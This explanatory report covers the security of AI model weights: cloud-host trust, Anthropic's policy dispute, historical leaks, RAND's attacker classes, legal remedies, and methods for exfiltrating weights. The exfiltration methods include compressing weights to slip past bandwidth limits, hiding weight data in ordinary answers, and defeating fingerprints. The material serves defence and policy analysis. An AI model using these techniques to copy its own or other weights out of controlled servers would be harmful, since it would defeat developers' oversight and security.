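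The design still required trusting the host. The technology for sharing encrypted memory between a main processor and an accelerator was not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for physical and hypervisor security in the meantime. Anthropic called the work an early sketch, so the article is not evidence that Claude runs this way on any particular cloud.

Newer Nvidia accelerators support confidential computing and encrypt data on its way to the chip. But Jain and colleagues point out that these accelerators do not encrypt the weights in their main memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The chip blocks unauthorised software from reading that memory, but someone who tampered with the hardware might still recover the weights. Confidential computing also adds about 10% to 20% to response times, and Jain and colleagues write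 that most inference runs without it.

A cheaper proposed defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory and shuffles the order of the layers. The authorised software keeps a map and runs the model at almost normal speed, while a thief who copied the raw memory would get disordered fragments. CloakLM also limits the spare PCIe capacity available for copying. It is meant to make theft harder, not impossible, and it does not protect against someone who controls the hypervisor or can read the map. It would therefore be more effective against a technician with a probe, or another customer, than against a cloud company that used its own hypervisor to steal the weights.

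Attestation has another weakness when the host also designs the hardware. The developer has to trust that the security hardware measures the software correctly and that nobody has stolen its signing key. Amazon designed Nitro, the system that isolates customers' machines on its cloud, so a developer that relies on Nitro's attestation is partly trusting Amazon. An outside review helps, but it cannot rule out a later change or a hidden flaw.

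Security specialists still consider this technology worth developing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The paper ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers, but independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

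### Staff controls, logs and contracts

A host can also limit what its own employees can do. Amazon designed Nitro so that its operators cannot log in to customers' machines, and promises this in its service terms. The security company NCC Group has reviewed the design. It also helps to separate duties so that, for example, the person who repairs a server cannot approve the release of a key.

A developer that runs its own key server can log every use of the key and investigate unexpected requests. The logs would not reveal someone reading the weights from memory after an authorised machine had decrypted them. For an especially dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

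A contract can forbid the host from inspecting or copying the weights, but the developer can enforce it only after discovering a breach. The host's commercial interests probably offer more protection. If Anthropic caught SpaceX copying Claude, SpaceX could lose about $15 billion a year, and other customers would have reason to leave as well.

### Sealed models on a customer's own hardware

Developers can use the same technology to deliver a proprietary model to a customer's premises. Google offers Gemini this way through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in the customer's data centre. Nvidia has published a general design in which the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights while the customer controls the input data and where the answers go.

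Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design should stop an administrator from reading the weights in memory or copying them unencrypted from a disk. The design does not cover physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing that leak from a working chip), or a compromised administrator who controls the release of keys. The *Security Model* from Cohere, a Canadian developer, gives a similar list for the company's own sealed product and adds that whoever operates the machines can still stop or restart them.

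These gaps may be acceptable when the customer is a bank or a hospital, which is unlikely to take its own servers apart to steal a model. A rival developer would have more to gain and might employ chip engineers who could try. If Apple's reported access to Gemini is through a sealed copy, Google is probably relying on the contract as well as the seal.

### The dispute over Anthropic's security policy

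In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by storing Claude's weights on competitors' computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, then in force, required models under its "ASL-3" security standard to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal their weights, including "corporate espionage teams".

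The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources. Since May 2025 it had also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

Habryka reasoned that Claude's weights were in ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access. The team could, for instance, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of Claude to a different machine, and a competent team could then extract the weights. Since the policy promised protection from corporate espionage, he concluded that Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

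Habryka did not claim that anyone had stolen Claude, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft at about 50%, but gave only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud platforms. He would not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote to him that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed Habryka's concerns.

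Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point publicly and called Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He was mainly worried about individuals or small groups of terrorists getting hold of a model. He thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough for models of that period.

Habryka inferred from the replies that Anthropic counted the cloud companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, although Anthropic had not put it that way. Karnofsky explained that by sophisticated insiders he meant people with authorised access to the weights. The policy's definition is broader, and he was not sure why. Habryka answered that most people who could physically reach the machines had no such authorisation, so the exclusion would not apply to them.

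| Possible thief | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading after he clarified it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud company employee with authorised access | Covered | Excluded |
| Cloud company employee or executive who can reach the machines but has no authorisation | Covered | Apparently covered |

Habryka has the stronger case on the wording. When Anthropic explained the exclusion in the policy's change log, it referred to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which most naturally means Anthropic's own employees. Karnofsky pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a broader meaning. He also said he would push for clearer language in the next version.

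It is harder to judge whether a host could extract the weights. Anthropic said in June 2025 that it would rely on its providers for physical security, which supports Habryka's premise. Karnofsky guessed that unauthorised people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he was not personally confident of that. Clinton was in a better position to know, but gave no details that an outsider could check.

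Karnofsky also wrote that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka was surprised by the implication that anyone there did. Karnofsky's remark suggests that some people at a host may have permission to handle Claude's weights, but he did not name a company or confirm that such people exist.

### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

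Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but drops the list of attackers and the definitions of insiders that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over. It also recommends that any developer whose models can automate AI research have much stronger security, roughly enough to resist leading state-backed hackers. Under that recommendation, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to defend their weights against one another.

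Anthropic now describes its weight security in its risk reports. The August 2026 edition still includes corporate espionage among the threats its protections address, and still excludes sophisticated insiders, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The edition lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the servers. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the controls without saying which six. It expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computers from providers whose security is uneven.

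## Theft and leaks of weights, and the defences against them

In 2022, intruders took an image model from a startup's code repositories. In 2023 and 2024, two language models leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders. None of the best-known leaks of model weights, including these, began with a cloud company copying a customer's files.

### Three models that got out

The startup NovelAI sells a service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Three days later intruders broke into its GitHub account and other repositories, and the weights soon circulated online along with source code. Hobbyists ran the model at home for free. They also merged it with other versions of Stable Diffusion, which worked because all of them derived from the same original model.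 Many of the anime models shared over the following months, such as Anything V3, probably contain some of NovelAI's weights, though repeated merging made this hard to prove.

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but this didn't have much effect.

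Some of the best-known work on LLaMA, including Vicuna, came from academics who could have got the weights from Meta anyway. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, because the licence did not let them republish LLaMA. Anyone with the leaked weights could add these differences to them to get Vicuna's weights. Rival companies gained less from the leak, since they could not openly sell a product built on the leaked weights. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

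In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a proprietary model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. He said the leaked copy used fewer bits per weight than the original and carried a watermark. Mistral did not demand its removal, and Mensch only suggested on the model's page that the poster might consider attribution. Hobbyists converted the file to a format suitable for fine-tuning and merged it into new models, such as Midnight Miqu.

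*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites news reports on LLaMA and Miqu as evidence that a leading model has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. In both cases the developer had chosen to share copies, so its own security mattered less than whether the recipients kept them private. A frontier developer that licensed its weights to a rival would likewise depend on the rival's employees not to leak them.

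The public knows about these leaks because the people responsible posted the files. A company or government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to hide it, so the known leaks are poor evidence of how often that happens.

### The record for frontier models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illicit access to their weights, and for details of their defences.

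The letters warned that such a theft could immediately erase the American lead in AI if China were responsible, and could endanger all of humanity if a hostile group were. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on the letters, contrasted the many alleged cases of Chinese companies distilling American models with the few known cases of stolen weights. The companies that received the letters did not immediately respond to Reuters.

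On 29 April, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). In their letter to Amazon, they asked how many Chinese nationals it employed and how many of them had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, as Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported.

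In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported on confidential assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. This is weak reassurance because most sophisticated intruders go unnoticed for years, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

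### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Four categories cover fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access-control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, including distillation and the partial extraction of weights through an API; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and the use of people through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates.

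The framework also has five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class, assuming the target was an average technology company. Eight attacks were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company could therefore defend itself well against criminals and still have no protection against some methods that states use.

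Each security level should stop one more class of attacker, and includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Access controls and logs; multifactor authentication; encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies across the network; outside security reviews |
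| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

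A rival developer acting without a state's help would belong to the third class, which includes industrial espionage organisations. SL3 is therefore the most relevant level for theft by a competitor. Much of SL3 concerns employees, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can.

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the highest. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a priority. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

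RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do may already be too low. If AI agents can carry out intrusions like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, less skilled attackers may now manage what RAND expected only of experienced groups.

### Where developers stand

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic said both companies rated at or slightly below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the Financial Times that neither company fully met SL3. If this is right, both are close to SL3, the level meant to stop a rival's spies, but well short of the level meant to stop a capable state. The assessments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which requirements the companies missed or whether those gaps would help a competitor.

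Neither company disputed the rating in its reply. Anthropic told the Financial Times that defending against advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. It reserves the highest level for models that can carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of AI companies' safety plans, objects that these levels are only recommendations, with no details to make them credible. The levels are also targets for future models, so they do not show how well Google protects Gemini now.

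In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model, partly to improve the security of its weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was not a response to any specific incident, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic had also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

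### How size protects weights

Even after breaking into a server that holds the weights, a remote thief still has to get the file out. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, whereas a stolen password or a description of the model's architecture takes up almost nothing. The minimum time for the transfer is

transfer time = file size / permitted outgoing bandwidth

A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabyte a second and about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. The slower rate gives the security team much more time to notice.

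A language model can work behind such a narrow connection because its answers are short. At 2 kilobytes per answer, 1 megabyte a second can carry 500 answers a second, or 43 million a day. The largest services need more, and the limits on separate servers add up, so a developer has to consider the total across all sites that hold a copy.

Images and audio need far more bandwidth than text. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that sending a user ten pages of text a day takes about 30 kilobytes, and that adding one image raises this about fiftyfold. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that deliver images and audio, so that the model's connection can stay low-bandwidth.

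Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 protections. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4, but its experts debated them heatedly. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work. Bandwidth limits also don't stop someone with physical access, whether employed by the developer or a cloud host, from leaving with a drive.

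### How far compression weakens the defence

A thief could send less data by compressing the weights first. Companies that compress models for everyday use need the result to run efficiently, but a thief only needs to be able to rebuild a working model from the file later. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a thief could make the weights if they used further training to repair the damage from compression.

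Their best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%, but the retrained model predicted ordinary text noticeably less well than the original. The researchers describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

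Compression degraded a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, more. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and to 65.5% at 3 bits. The model had received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so a thief who trained it for longer might recover more of the lost performance.

The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that compression could reach 100-fold or more. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but did not test what the model could still do. Even a small average error could ruin abilities that depend on a few important weights.

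If a trillion-parameter model survived compression as well as Qwen2-1.5B did, a terabyte file with 8 bits per parameter would shrink about sevenfold.

| Permitted outgoing rate | Original file, 1 terabyte | After sevenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 24 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 4 hours |
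| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 40 hours |

Compression could therefore shorten a theft from more than a week to a weekend. Bandwidth limits remain useful, because a developer can offset sevenfold compression by making the limit seven times stricter, if its customers' traffic still fits within it.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model's weights harder to compress by training them to be less alike. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder. They had more success with watermarks, which can help trace a stolen copy but do not prevent theft.

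### Compressing the answers instead

Developers can also compress their models' answers before they leave the secure servers, which allows a tighter limit on outgoing data without serving fewer customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). In the simplest, a model rewrote its answer more briefly, and software then compressed the text to about 3% of the original size, using a second language model to predict each word. Text written by a model therefore seems to shrink more than the model's weights can without serious damage, which favours the defender.

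They also tested a more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and then asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about the solution. Only the ten answers, or 10 bits, had to leave the secure server. Depending on the test, Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had originally got wrong but Opus could solve.

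Much of this improvement came from giving Haiku more time to think. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23.3% of its mistakes with Opus's answers and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it corrected 6.9% with Opus and 10.8% without. Ten bits therefore cannot replace a full answer, and the shorter rewrites are the more practical result for security.

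### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls a server could also hide pieces of the weights in answers to customers that look ordinary. A bandwidth limit alone would not distinguish these from genuine answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check based on how a language model chooses its words.

The software picks each token using a random number. If the provider records the prompt, the answer and the seed for the random numbers, a separate trusted computer can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same tokens. Small rounding differences between chips sometimes change the choice, but in the experiments only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. Anyone hiding data in the answers would have to stay within those small differences or risk detection.

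On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models tested, this reduced the information that someone could hide in the answers without detection to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. The researchers estimate that stealing a terabyte through a service that sends about a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is the worst case, and a real thief would probably need longer.

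The check can require little computation, because the trusted computer can process a whole answer at once instead of generating it word by word, and only has to examine a random sample of answers. But it works only if the thief cannot tamper with that computer or its records, predict which answers it will examine, or send data by another route. The researchers tested it with 500 prompts and models of at most 30 billion parameters, not at the scale of a frontier service.

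The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the body. For every million tokens checked, investigators could face up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate, but about 100 at the second.

If outgoing traffic is limited to 1 megabyte a second and stolen weights can be hidden in only 0.5% of it, a thief would need more than six years to extract a terabyte. Compressing the weights sevenfold would cut this to about 11 months, by which time the developer would probably have released a better model.

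The extra time helps the defender only if someone is monitoring for theft. If the security team has a 1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day, a thief has about an 89% chance of completing a 12-day transfer but only about a 4% chance of completing an 11-month one. With a daily chance of 0.1%, which Brown and colleagues assume in their model, even the 11-month transfer would succeed about 72% of the time.

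### What a rival could do with stolen weights

A competing developer could most safely use a stolen model by running it privately. Its engineers could have the model write code, generate training data or grade their own models' answers, with no provider to log their requests or cut them off. If the model had already been released, theft might offer only a modest advantage over its API, since a company can already buy answers or collect them through other people's accounts. Theft would offer much more if the model's developer had kept it in-house, because there would be no API.

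The rival could benefit publicly by distilling the stolen model into a new one and releasing that instead. It could also study the stolen model's architecture. A frontier developer would have to weigh these benefits against the stolen model's short useful life and the damage if anyone discovered the theft.

### Recognising a stolen copy

If the owner can examine the suspect's weights, it can recognise an unaltered copy with near certainty because the numbers match. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the copy usually still resembles the original. Models trained separately from different random starting points would not have such similar weights.

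More heavily altered models are harder to judge. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. The group had compared how widely the weights varied from layer to layer in the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the allegation, and critics objected that the same measure gave high scores to other pairs of models. A high correlation is weak evidence of copying unless researchers know how often unrelated models produce one.

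A developer can make its weights easier to identify by marking them in advance. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where a copy was made. They could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. If a developer gave each cloud host a differently marked copy, it could learn which host had held a leaked one. But 1.2 million tokens is very little training, and the researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark.

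These methods require the suspect's weights, which a rival would normally keep secret. A developer can instead train its model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then check for that answer in a suspicious model through an API. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a fingerprint can survive fine-tuning. But Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints are therefore less reliable against an AI company that expects the test than against a careless thief.

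Fingerprinting would help an owner catch a rival that released a lightly modified copy of a stolen model more easily than one that distilled it, because a distilled model has different weights. Even if the distilled model called itself by the original model's name, that would not prove much, as the dispute over Kimi K3 showed. If the rival used the model only internally, the owner would be unable to test it.

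The rival's own employees might be a greater risk to it. Running a frontier model takes many chips and usually several engineers, who would probably notice an unfamiliar architecture or ask where the file came from. Any of them could alert the weights' owner, and some might later work there. The rival could then face prosecution or a lawsuit, and customers might stop trusting it with their data.

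These deterrents would be weaker for a company that received stolen weights from its own government. Officials could limit who knew about the theft and protect the company from prosecution at home. The company's domestic customers might also have little choice but to stay.

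## The law on sharing, taking and exporting weights

A developer that found its weights on a rival's servers would probably rely first on trade secret law, because copyright may not protect weights and a contract binds only the companies that signed it. Export controls and competition law can block or complicate transfers that both companies want. Most disputes so far have arisen in the United States.

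### Weights as trade secrets

US federal law can protect almost any business or technical information as a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The weights of a proprietary frontier model should easily meet the second condition, because they are very expensive to produce and the attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer.

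The first condition depends on how the developer behaves. Its measures need only be reasonable, so a break-in does not by itself end the protection. For weights, a judge would probably look for confidentiality agreements, limits on who can open the file, access logs and encryption. If a developer publicly promised strong security and then neglected it, the other side could argue that its measures were not reasonable.

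A developer that shares its weights with people who have no duty to keep them confidential can lose trade secret protection for them. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such a disclosure ends the owner's property right in the secret. A developer that licenses its weights to another company therefore needs that company to accept a duty of confidentiality, extend it to its contractors, and delete its copies when the licence ends.

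A leak can end trade secret protection even if the owner did nothing wrong. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, requires that the information be "actually secret". In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had reposted code for decrypting DVDs, because the code had probably spread too widely to remain a secret. Mistral could have sued whoever leaked Miqu, but it would have had little chance against the hobbyists who downloaded the model later, especially after Mistral's chief executive asked only for attribution.

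Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. API providers forbid this in their terms of service. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, it is an open question whether breaking those terms turns lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation, the legal term for wrongly taking or using a secret. The firm treats *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) as the closest precedent. The defendants in that case used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days, and the appeals court held that collecting public quotes on that scale could still be misappropriation.

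### What the owner can recover

Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836*, a court can order a company to stop using a trade secret. It can also compensate the owner for its losses and award any profit the other company made that this compensation does not already cover, or it can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the damages. An owner of stolen weights would want an order to delete every copy, and might also ask the court to order the deletion of any student model the other company had trained with them.

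In extraordinary circumstances, a court can send federal officers to seize a trade secret without warning the other side. The owner has to show, among other things, that the other side has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure is less suited to model weights than to a stolen prototype, because someone can copy the weights to another country in minutes.

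Theft of trade secrets is also a crime. An individual faces up to ten years in prison for each offence, according to the statute as reproduced by WIPO. An organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs it avoided, so if stolen weights saved a company $1 billion in development, the fine could in theory reach $3 billion. The penalties are higher for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

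### The Ding and xAI cases

Neither of the two best-known recent cases involved weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account while developing ties with two Chinese technology companies. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists stolen secrets about Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but no model weights.

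In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

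In the second case, xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of acquiring trade secrets through former xAI employees who had allegedly taken source code for the Grok chatbot and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. She dismissed that version on 15 June without allowing another. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

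The amended complaint centred on Xuechen Li, an xAI engineer who gave a presentation to OpenAI staff while applying for a job there. xAI said Li's slides included details of its "training recipes and checkpoints". A slide can describe checkpoints, which are saved weights, without containing them. The June ruling, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), mentions no allegation that OpenAI obtained Grok's weights.

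Lin decided that asking a candidate to describe past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The word "confidential" on the first slide did not change this, because OpenAI's engineers could have thought it referred to Li's agreement to keep the recruitment secret. She also held that a company does not misappropriate a secret merely by possessing it or passively receiving it.

A rival caught with a full set of weights would find these arguments harder to use. Its engineers could hardly mistake the file for ordinary work experience, and running the model would count as use. The criminal statute is also stricter about possession. It covers anyone who knowingly possesses a stolen secret if they intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know or intend that this will harm the owner.

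xAI obtained a court order that kept Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This protected xAI's secrets but weakened its case against OpenAI, since Li never had a chance to use them there, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out. In June heise online's *AI secrets* reported that xAI's separate suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way.

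If xAI's suit against OpenAI had gone ahead, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what former xAI employees took. The law firm Beck Reed Riden considers this especially difficult in AI, because even a model's developer often can't trace an ability to a particular piece of code or training method. The firm suggests looking for suspiciously fast progress, as in *WeRide v. Huang* (2019). In that case, a self-driving car company demonstrated abilities ten weeks after its founder had left a competitor, and an expert testified that the company could not have developed them independently in that time.

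Weights are easier to trace than methods because an expert can compare the two companies' files once a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. But the owner first needs enough evidence to reach that stage.

### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright would give developers a stronger claim in one respect, because it binds everyone who copies a work, including people who did not sign a contract or know about a theft. But Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers may not own a copyright in either the weights or the outputs, which is one reason many of the terms they attach to their models may be unenforceable.

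US copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data, the architecture and the learning rate, but software sets each weight by repeated calculation, and nobody chooses its value. A developer could reply that copyright protects photographs because of the photographer's creative choices, even though a machine produces the details of the image. Henderson and Lemley think that even if a court accepted this, weights are probably functional artefacts, which copyright does not protect. Their second argument seems stronger, since a weight's only purpose is to make the model work.

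Copyright can, however, protect the software around the model, such as inference code, as it does other computer programs. Intruders who take code along with the weights, as they did from NovelAI, therefore risk an additional claim.

A company that receives another developer's weights may face copyright claims over the works used to train them. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If the Munich view prevails, a licensee that copies the weights onto its own servers could also be liable to the songwriters, and would want the licensor to cover that risk.

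If copyright does not protect weights, a developer depends more on its contracts. Breaking a condition of a copyright licence can be infringement, but without copyright the developer can sue only the other party to the contract, and only for breach. A licence for weights therefore has to state who may see them, whether the recipient may modify or distil them, and what happens to the copies and any derived models when the licence ends.

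### Terms of service and how providers enforce them

Ordinary API customers accept contracts that restrict how they may use the service. The table compares the standard business terms in force in 2025, though large customers can negotiate their own.

| Provider | Reverse engineering | Competing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbids attempts to discover the models' underlying components, except where the law allows them | Forbids using outputs to develop competing models, but allows some internal classifiers and fine-tuning within OpenAI's own service |
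| Anthropic | Forbids reverse engineering or duplicating the service | Forbids using the service to build a competing product or train competing models without Anthropic's approval |
| Google (Gemini API) | Forbids extracting or replicating any component, and names parameter weights as an example | Forbids using the service to develop models that compete with it |

Anthropic's ban on building competing products is the broadest because it covers more than models. Read literally, it would forbid a company from using Claude to write code for a rival coding assistant, even if nobody trained a model on Claude's answers.

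Anthropic cited its terms of service when it cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude in the summer of 2025. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of the terms. OpenAI said that evaluating other companies' models was standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

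Anthropic had already reduced the coding startup Windsurf's access to Claude that June, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies with majority owners in unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate.

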